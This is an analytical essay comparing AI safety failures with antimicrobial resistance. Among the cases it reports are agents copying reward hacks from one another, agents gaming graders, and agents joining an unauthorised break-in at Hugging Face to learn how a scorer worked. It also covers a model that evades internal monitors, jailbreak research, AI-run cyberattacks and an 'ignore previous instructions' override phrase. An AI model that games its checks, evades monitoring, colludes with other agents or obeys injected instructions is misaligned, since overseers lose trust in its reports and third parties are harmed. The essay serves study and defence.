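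The unseen test for reward hacking consisted of choices in text adventure games, and the model had only about two billion adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. The best method also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by ten points, though the researchers could not rule out chance as the cause. They did not test whether any of the ten improvements would survive extensive further training with rewards. That is the hardest condition for a fix to reward hacking, because a cheat that earns reward could return in any round of training.

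### How cheats spread between agents

Most tests examine one agent at a time, but developers increasingly let agents work in teams and read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when one of these agents cheats. He ran 17 experiments, recording the design and predictions for each beforehand. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in, and about 80% of these used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

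Every problem included one faulty test. Suppose a test requires an addition program to return 5 for 2 + 2. A correct program fails it, and the only way to pass is to write a special rule for that input, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit the correct code or stop and report the fault.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read the code their teammates had submitted, which was marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents copied the method from one another without further training, somewhat as bacteria pass on plasmids.

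Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record cheated anyway. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The same warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat, when 20% of agents cheated, than afterward, when 82% did.

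Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. He did not randomly assign which agents later had cheating neighbours, so the experiments with planted records are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

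Cheating did not always spread. On one of the two problems in the network experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A fresh agent that took over with only the notes of one that had seen an accepted cheat was hardly more likely to cheat on a new problem than an agent without that history. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. That is encouraging, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were programming problems that agents could not fully pass without cheating, which probably encouraged cheating more than most real work does.

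Cheating has also spread without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents trying to prove mathematical statements. The automatic grader banned four commands, but one agent found a permitted command that let it make a statement trivially true by changing its meaning. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 of its remaining problems.

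The largest known case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents that began looking for a cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so, like the agents in Vaid's experiments, they had no honest way to score.

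The message board may not have turned honest agents into cheats. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. But the board still made them more dangerous. METR found that they achieved things together that none of them could have done alone.

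## Misuse: safety claims that depended on what models could not yet do

People also use AI to commit crimes, although no criminal directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A developer that says such misuse is under control may mean that its safeguards work, including the staff who look for abuse and close accounts. It may instead mean that the model is too weak to help much even if it cooperates fully, which safety researchers call an *inability argument*. METR relied on similar reasoning in October 2026, when it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

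An inability argument is very strong while it holds, because a jailbreak doesn't help an attacker if the model cannot do the job. But it stops holding as models improve, even if nobody trains them to do harm. The Decoder reports AISI's view that skill at cyberattacks increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. The argument can also fail for a model that has not changed. In one simulated attack, a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no extra skill.

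Once a model is strong enough to help with misuse, its developer has to rely entirely on safeguards, perhaps for the first time. The lack of many serious incidents with earlier, weaker models is poor evidence that those safeguards work, because there would have been few such incidents even without safeguards.

### From small help to a campaign run mostly by AI

In February 2024, OpenAI closed accounts linked to five hacking groups with ties to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used its models for tasks such as translating documents, fixing code and drafting deceptive emails. OpenAI said that GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what attackers could already do with public tools.

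That was probably accurate. The Last Ones, one of AISI's *cyber ranges* (simulated networks for testing hacking skills), requires 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 with the same computing budget.

Attackers were already using models that could not complete every step of an attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. They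 got into only a few targets, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check.

If Anthropic's account is right, the model was capable enough to help the attackers, and its refusals did not stop them. Monitoring detected the campaign only after it had begun, and Anthropic then closed the accounts and warned the victims.

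The AI did an unusual amount of the campaign alone, but using Claude to prepare attacks was common among the abusers Anthropic caught. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of the 832 accounts in a later Anthropic dataset had used AI to write malware. Only 6.5% had used it for help moving through a network they had already entered.

### Why the ability to complete an attack can appear suddenly

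In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten runs. Anthropic had limited access to the model so that defenders could prepare. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in two of ten runs, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

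A model can go from never completing a long attack to completing it often with a fairly small improvement in skill. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model succeeds at each with probability q, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is

q³²

With an 80% chance of success at each step, the model finishes fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. It finishes 3% of attempts at 90% per step, 38% at 97%, and 72% at 99%. Real agents can retry failed steps, so the formula is only a rough guide. But it shows why a developer who tracks only completed attacks may see none until shortly before the model becomes dangerous. The average number of steps completed gives an earlier warning.

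### AISI's hardest test

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems and software that looks for intruders. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberate weak path for the model to find. A model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover a scrambled copy of the research administrator's password (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

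AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." He added that the models had solved it the first time AISI tested them.

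The network was in some ways easier to attack than a well-run company's. No security staff watched it, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the newest security updates. A router AISI had set up wrongly also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

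AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. That is the right way to check an inability argument. On this evidence, nobody can argue that either Astra model is unable to attack a small network without active defenders.

### Safety thresholds built on such tests

AI companies use tests like these to decide when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold by September, according to OpenAI's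 *Path to Astra* (2026).

A threshold works best if a test shows a model approaching it. Zero Energy's pass rate jumped from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for its successor, so it gave no such warning. Nor can the pass rate now show whether the next model is better still. For now, time and cost can still show improvement. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, but took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

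Test builders are struggling to keep up. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, while OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in seven months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

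The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, and that neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. A developer could truthfully say that Astra cannot yet solve Elite challenges, but after what happened to Zero Energy, it would be unwise to assume that will still be true in a year.

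OpenAI released Astra on 3 September because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough, rather than arguing that the model was too weak to be dangerous. It also limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, or about fivefold. Filters and account checks should stop some of the rest. But if a successful jailbreak of Astra helps an attacker more than five times as much as one of Sol, the improvement in refusals does not offset the greater danger.

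Greater ability can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded internal monitors when testers told it to. Those monitors mainly look for actions the model takes without permission, but developers rely on similar monitoring to catch people who misuse the model.

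### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were finding far more flaws in their software, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. Either the two statements concerned different kinds of evidence, or the rise had begun before most experts could see it.

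The NCSC has fairly direct evidence of a link to AI, because organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that let an AI model plan and carry out a break-in. Security professionals originally built them to test their clients' defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the most prominent is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The NCSC named five others. It did not say how many attacks it had counted, so the size of the rise is unclear.

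The FBI's evidence is also direct. Its 5 December warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), described largely automated campaigns against organisations around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. An executive order requires the term, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The FBI drew on its own investigations and on reports from others, and listed signs that identify Artex, such as its name in network traffic. Other signs it listed, such as rapid bursts of requests, could also come from ordinary automated tools. The FBI named no victims and gave no total. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

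Japan's figures are the most striking, but their link to AI is the weakest. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. At that pace, October's total would be about 1,600, more than eight times that of a spring month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count includes all unauthorised access, with or without AI. A single breach at a supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports.

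Together, these reports are good evidence that criminals now use AI agents routinely, but they do not establish how much of the rise in attacks AI caused. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. Investigators may overlook the most careful attackers, because those who leave a tool's name in the victim's records are the easiest to recognise.

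### Where attackers go when one model refuses

Attackers have to connect Artex to a powerful model because it has none of its own. The NCSC said that attackers were combining such frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other programs use a model, and these resellers sell that access without the developer's permission. Many attackers did not need to jailbreak the best-protected models, so the autumn attacks are weak evidence about how well those models resist jailbreaks.

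This is *displacement*, in which attackers move to another model when one becomes harder to misuse. In FAR.AI's comparison, the cost of finding a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between different companies' closed models, which suggests that some attackers need only switch companies. Others buy resold access, which makes it harder for a developer to tell who is using the model. OpenAI, for instance, refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky, but a reseller can mix many customers' requests in one account.

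Displacement can also make a developer's figures overstate the fall in misuse. If 1,000 attackers use a model and a new filter drives away 900, the developer will record a 90% fall even if all 900 continue elsewhere. Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid its monitoring. Such misuse continues uncounted, like malaria infections that a rapid test misses.

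Open-weight models are the hardest to control, because a user can remove their refusal training and the developer cannot close an account or take back a copy. Developers of open-source attack tools cannot take back copies either. The developer of Artex, one such tool, released it in July 2026 and took down the original on 8 October after reports of misuse. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints an FBI alert from November, says that Artex continued to spread through copies, modified versions and a commercial edition. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 (90%) of which first appeared after the takedown. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

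### What a lag of six or seven months is worth

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with roughly GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills in March or early April 2027. Even a perfect safeguard on Astra would only delay attackers' access to such skills, unless open-weight developers stop releasing stronger models or find safeguards that users cannot remove.

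The delay is valuable if defenders use it. Suppose Astra lets them find many flaws in software, and they fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. By the time an open-weight model catches up, 20% to 25% of the flaws would remain. If fixing half takes a year, about 70% would remain, and the safeguard would have helped much less.

In August 2026, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that hospitals and companies could soon be at risk from AI-enabled attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026).

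The lag is an average over tests, so an open-weight model might catch up sooner in some skills than in others. Many attackers do not need the best model anyway. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected most of the less advanced hacking groups to adopt or adapt commercial and open-source models, and the attacks it saw in autumn 2026 required no capability unique to Astra.

### Defences that do not depend on the model

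The NCSC's November statement also contains the best argument against alarm. None of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, at least for now. If organisations can stop the attacks, it matters less whether every AI model refuses to help.

AI helps software developers fix flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month.

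But good practice has to be more thorough than before. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems and has secured all but one. A human attacker with time to check 50 of them at random has a 5% chance of finding the open one. An AI agent that checks all 1,000 will find it. The NCSC warned that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. David Chismon, one of its senior technologists, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

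The NCSC's reassurance also covers only the attacks it had seen by late November. Zero Energy followed many of the practices the agency recommends, and the NCSC had reviewed its design, yet both Astra models broke in. The test did not measure whether security staff would have noticed and stopped them. On the day AISI published the result, the NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), described progress in AI as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". Good practice is probably enough against most of today's criminals, but it is less clear that it will be enough once they can run a model like Astra without safeguards.

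### Biological misuse

Claims about biological weapons have changed in a similar way. In January 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave people "at most a mild uplift" in planning a biological threat. In May 2025, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, would give meaningful help to people with basic technical training. Two months later, OpenAI began to treat its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. Both companies called these steps precautions, not proof of danger, and both added stronger safeguards. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests with both peaceful and harmful uses when they come from users OpenAI has flagged as high-risk. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so a capable model removes fewer of the obstacles than it does in hacking.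 But protecting people from a new disease takes longer than updating software, so a delay of six or seven months is less useful. The absence of attacks is also much weaker evidence of safety than in hacking, where failures are frequent enough to count.

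## How far the comparison between microbes and AI failures holds

Bacteria, malaria parasites, people who write jailbreaks and AI models in training can all get around a defence that used to stop them. They do so in different ways, and the differences affect which lessons from medicine apply to AI.

| Question | Antibiotics | Malaria | Type 2 polio vaccine | Jailbreaks and misuse | Reward hacking |
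|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What adapts? | Bacteria | Parasites and mosquitoes | The weakened virus in the vaccine | People, often with AI tools | The model in training, and agents that copy each other |
| How fast? | Years | Years to decades | 12 to 18 months | Minutes to months | Days, or one training run |
| Can it plan ahead? | No | No | No | Yes | Training cannot, but a capable model can |
| How does a trick spread? | Inheritance and plasmids | Inheritance, then mosquito bites and travel | Infection | Copied text and software | Further training and copied text |
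| Does evasion have a cost? | Often slower growth | Sometimes | No, the changes help the virus spread | Less accurate answers, but the loss is shrinking | No, unless someone catches the cheat |
| Who can change the defence? | Doctors, if another drug works | Governments and donors | Governments, acting together | The developer, except for downloaded copies | The developer |
| Is failure visible? | Yes, where laboratories test for it | Not if the test misses the parasite | Rarely, since most infections cause no symptoms | Often not | Often not, because the score goes up |

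When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can change it for every user at once. After the jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic brought the model back with a new filter in under three weeks. Doctors who learn that a drug is failing may have to wait years for a replacement. Developers can also run an attack thousands of times against identical copies of a model and record every attempt.

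Other differences favour attackers. A resistant bacterium has to reach its next patient alive, but anyone can send a written jailbreak to a thousand people in seconds at no cost. Developers also lose the advantage of hosting a model once they release its files, because they cannot recall them. Health services similarly cannot take back live polio vaccine from children who are already shedding the virus.

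### What it costs to evade a defence

Resistance often slows a bacterium's growth, which gives doctors some hope of reversing it. Suppose half the bacteria in a population are resistant and, without the drug, leave 10% fewer descendants per generation than the rest. After 20 generations without it, the resistant share falls to about 11%. A written jailbreak does not fade from disuse, so someone can store it for years and then use it on any model whose developer has not protected against it.

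Attackers may pay in another way, because a jailbroken model can give worse answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss by making models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, jailbreaking them, and checking the answers. They defined the tax as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst reduced it by 92% in mathematics.

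Jailbreaks reduce models' performance less as the models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of science questions. Performance fell by an average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that AISI announced in February 2026, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the filters on three protected models. Versions of the attack that evaded the filters better did not produce worse answers.

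These were multiple-choice questions, and the jailbreaks may impair practical work more. In a preliminary experiment, a selection of them reduced performance by 40% on average on a task that required the model to act on its own. Even so, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers not to rely on this loss in a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough to use. Relying on it would be similar to the mistake doctors made when they hoped that resistant tuberculosis would be too weak to spread.

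An attacker's ability to plan matters most when a developer combines defences. A bacterium usually needs luck to acquire two rare mutations, but an attacker who knows that a product has two filters can work out a trick for each and use both at once. Combining tricks may make the model less accurate, since jailbreaks that added more text to a request generally reduced accuracy more. But Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced it only slightly, which suggests that a good automated search can avoid most of the loss.

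### What Stewart and Chassang take from antibiotics

Harlan Stewart compared early efforts against antibiotic resistance with efforts to reduce the risk from advanced AI. He concluded that the people who worried about resistance had broader scientific support and better feedback.

His evidence on scientific support is weak. He notes that all four experts the British government consulted in 1947 agreed that unrestricted penicillin was dangerous. For AI, he cites a 2022 survey in which 18% of machine learning researchers thought that aligning AI with human goals was not a real or important problem. This compares four chosen advisers with a whole profession, most of which did not dismiss the problem. The survey also predates the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026. Agreement among scientists did not prevent much of the harm anyway, because governments still let farmers put antibiotics in feed.

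How quickly researchers can find out whether a safeguard works depends on the AI risk. Scientists had bred penicillin-resistant staphylococci in the laboratory by 1942, but, as Stewart points out, nobody can experiment on a superhuman AI that does not exist. For jailbreaks and reward hacking in current models, however, feedback is faster than it ever was for antibiotics, because a tester can learn within minutes whether an attack works. Feedback is slowest for rare disasters such as a biological attack, where a developer might learn that a safeguard was too weak only after people had died.

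Stewart also thinks the length of warning was similar. He counts at least 20 years from Fleming's lecture to the late 1960s, when he thinks resistance became urgent. But resistant staphylococci were already killing people in the 1950s, so it would be equally reasonable to say resistance became urgent then, which would cut the warning to less than a decade.

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) draws three practical lessons from antibiotics. One is that weak defences strengthen the adversary. Low doses of a drug favour partly resistant bacteria, and an AI agent that repeatedly encounters weak safeguards can learn to get around them. It can then leave instructions in a file for other agents, much as bacteria pass on plasmids. Something like this happened before the break-in at Hugging Face. An early agent posted its findings on the message board, along with a mistaken belief about how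 the scorer worked, and later agents picked up both.

This lesson applies only where something preserves what the agent learned, such as a shared file or further training. An agent that starts each task afresh carries nothing over from its last attempt, although a human attacker might learn from it. A weak safeguard may still be better than none, because it may stop people who make little effort. Chassang recommends detecting misbehaving agents early, containing them, and keeping other agents from reading what they have written.

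Chassang also argues that stress tests need oversight. Researchers have bred resistant bacteria to see which mutations to expect, and work on dangerous microbes requires safety reviews. He proposes similar rules for experiments that extend an AI system's abilities or look for ways around its safeguards, with stricter rules for more dangerous abilities. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, since it began as a test of hacking skills. But outside testers have found many of the weaknesses in AI safeguards, and a slow approval process could let criminals find such weaknesses first. The rules would therefore have to put few restrictions on low-risk testing.

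His proposal to hold some capability in reserve is less convincing. He suggests keeping the models that monitor other AI systems ahead of the ones in general use, just as hospitals save certain antibiotics for infections that resist the usual drugs. A reserve antibiotic stays effective as long as few bacteria encounter it, but a reserve model loses its lead whenever another company catches up, as OpenAI did within weeks of Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. A reserve model could still help temporarily, but a company would have to keep replacing it.

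Chassang acknowledges that AI agents, unlike bacteria, can think ahead, and he suggests insurgents as a better comparison in this respect. Because governments fighting an insurgency depend on civilians to identify insurgents, he recommends training AI agents to recognise and report misconduct by other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 came close to this in Vaid's experiments when it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat.

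### Arguments for a different comparison

*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences between biological and AI risks outweigh the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which scientists increasingly understand, while AI could do damage through computer systems, financial markets, governments and much else. Medicine also has established rules for reporting diseases and handling dangerous microbes, but the essay describes AI as having no clear standards and no body to receive reports.

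The breadth of AI's possible targets is a good reason not to copy biological regulation wholesale. It matters less for a narrow question, such as whether a filter that blocks last year's jailbreaks will block next year's. AI's standards are less mature than medicine's, but new laws and institutions can change that. If anything, the gap is a reason for AI companies to study how medicine built its reporting systems.

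One reader replied to the essay that whether a comparison is good depends on the point it is used to make. The essay's author partly agreed. He accepted the narrow claim that COVID-19 showed the value of acting early against something that grows exponentially, but rejected the claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens. The reader's general rule is better, though the author may be right that people often ignore it.

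In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) prefer a comparison with computer security. *Fine-tuning* is further training that adjusts a finished model, for instance to make it refuse harmful requests. They compare it to engineers' attempts to secure internet routing, the system that directs data between networks, long after others had built it without security in mind. The model has already learned to handle far more kinds of input than the safety training can cover, so a request in an unusual form may get through. They also argue that defenders cannot win an arms race in which attacks take much less effort than defences. As an example, they say that for 22 months, a short phrase telling OpenAI's models to ignore their previous instructions would override whatever a developer had told them to do. This probably overstates how reliably the phrase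 worked, since they rely on news and internet-culture articles, not on systematic tests.

Computer security is a better comparison for jailbreaks than medicine in several respects. The adversaries are people who plan, they can copy an attack exactly, and the defender can send out a fix. Williams-King and colleagues predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled defences. That has mostly held so far, since experts still break the best systems. But patching and layering defences has helped, because it has raised the time an expert needs to break a system from minutes to hours in some fields.

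Medicine is more useful for other questions. Security engineers usually face people who choose their methods, whereas reward hacking can arise during training without any deliberate choice. The history of malaria is also a better guide to what happens when funders lose interest because a programme has succeeded.

### Cases chosen because they failed

Famous reversals are a biased sample of claims of success, so they cannot show how often success lasts. The same is true of the malaria resurgences that Cohen and colleagues collected. In fact, malaria has seldom returned to countries that eliminated it.

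The same bias can mislead people about causes. Suppose that 18 of 20 failed claims relied on a static test, and so did 18 of 20 lasting claims. Someone who looked only at the failures could mistake reliance on a static test for a warning sign, even though it doesn't help predict which claims will fail. Researchers have to compare failures with successes to find out what matters.

Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, compared how soon resistance appeared to antimicrobial drugs and to the vaccines on the standard US schedule, plus smallpox vaccine. Microbes evolved resistance to most drugs, often within a few years, while most vaccines have kept working for decades. Their list probably makes vaccines look somewhat more durable than they are, because one that failed quickly would not have stayed on the schedule.

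They attribute the difference to two features of vaccines. A vaccine prepares the body before infection, so the immune system attacks while there are few microbes and therefore few mutants. It also trains the immune system to attack many parts of a microbe at once. After a tetanus booster, for example, a person may have about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin.

The exceptions support this explanation. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, kept the birds healthy but let the virus multiply and spread, and the virus evolved to overcome two generations of vaccines. A bacterium that infects farmed fish escaped its vaccine through a single mutation that removed several of the vaccine's targets at once. Timing also matters for drugs. HIV routinely becomes resistant to zidovudine when infected patients take it alone, but the drug cut the risk of infection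 fivefold when health workers took it soon after exposure.

For AI, the least biased evidence comes from testers such as AISI and FAR.AI, who choose which systems to test before they know the results. Their findings are a much better guide to the current state of safeguards than a list of famous jailbreaks.

### Whether the same mechanism is at work

If antibiotics and AI safeguards both failed after early success, they may still have failed in different ways, and the same remedy might not help both. Researchers have to check the mechanism separately for each AI problem.

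The comparison with microbes holds best for reward hacking. In a simple model of training, each strategy's share grows in proportion to how well it scores, which is also how biologists model natural selection. The process itself is therefore similar, although a capable model can also invent a cheat by reasoning. Jailbreaks are less like evolution because a person can design one from scratch, but automated attacks that keep and modify the most successful prompts are closer to it.

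Chassang tested how selection could affect AI agents by giving 100 of them simulated farms. The agents grew hops or barley, traded to make beer, then decided how much to send to humans and how much to invest in new farms. New farms inherited the written principles of the agents that won them, and every agent revised its principles after each round. Agents that gave less to humans could expand faster. Under the best set of principles he tried, the agents were supposed to send humans at least half of their beer when trading with partners committed to sharing, and 30% otherwise. They also refused to trade with selfish agents when most others were sharing. Humans still received only 33% of the beer overall, and their share declined over time.

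The experiment shows what can happen if being generous takes away an agent's chance to multiply. It does not show that real AI systems face that pressure, because Chassang built it into the game. He notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack apparently did not make full copies of themselves, although ideas did spread between them.

The lesson from malaria's return applies to AI whether or not parasites resemble software, because it concerns whether people keep paying to prevent a problem they no longer see. Governments cut malaria programmes when cases became rare, and a company could cut its monitoring team when jailbreaks become rare.

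Kennedy and Read's explanation of why vaccines last suggests that AI safeguards should also act early and check many things at once. The comparison is only a source of ideas to test, but experiments on AI give some direct support for both. In Vaid's experiments, a warning about a cheat worked much better when given before the system had accepted the cheat than afterwards. Anthropic's two filters work better together because they make different mistakes.

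### Removing a weakness by design

Some security problems, such as memory errors, have nearly disappeared because engineers changed the design that made them possible. Suppose a program reserves space for 100 numbers, and a bug lets someone write a 101st. The extra number overwrites whatever the computer has stored next to the list, and a skilled attacker can use this to take control of the machine. The older programming languages C and C++ allow such mistakes. For decades, engineers fixed them one at a time and added protections that attackers learned to bypass.

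Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. Some checks happen before the program can run, and others stop it if it tries to write outside the list. Google (2024) reported that memory errors fell from 76% of the security flaws in its Android phone software in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its engineers wrote more new code in safer languages. The number of such flaws also fell, so their smaller share was not just due to a rise in other kinds. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20%.

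He also reports one potential memory flaw in about five million lines of Rust, and engineers fixed it before release. Android's C and C++ code historically had about 1,000 such flaws per million lines. One flaw is too few for a precise estimate, but even five would be one per million lines, a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. People have had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

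The guarantee holds only if Rust's tools work correctly and programmers take care in the roughly 4% of Android's Rust code that they mark as "unsafe", where they can bypass some of the checks. The flaw that Vander Stoep describes arose in such code, and a separate protection would have stopped attackers from exploiting it. Android also still contains a lot of C and C++. Rust doesn't protect against other weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, so attackers can switch to those.

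High assurance can also be very expensive. According to Williams-King and colleagues, NASA spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to reach 0.01 errors per 1,000 lines. That is about four errors in the whole program, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 in ordinary professional code of the same length. Rust is an encouraging exception, because Android's engineers spend about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++.

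### Why prompt injection needs a different solution

Engineers also found a design that prevents *SQL injection*, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. In this design, the website sends its own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

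David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous, although they look similar. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them. Developers can train it to give some text priority, but they cannot make it incapable of following instructions in the rest. He therefore thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and advises them to limit the damage it can do. His warning also shows that a comparison within computer security can mislead as easily as one with medicine.

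*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to limit that damage. All follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, nothing in that text should be able to trigger a harmful action. In one design, the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and send one message to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry then cannot change the recipient, but it can still change what the message says.

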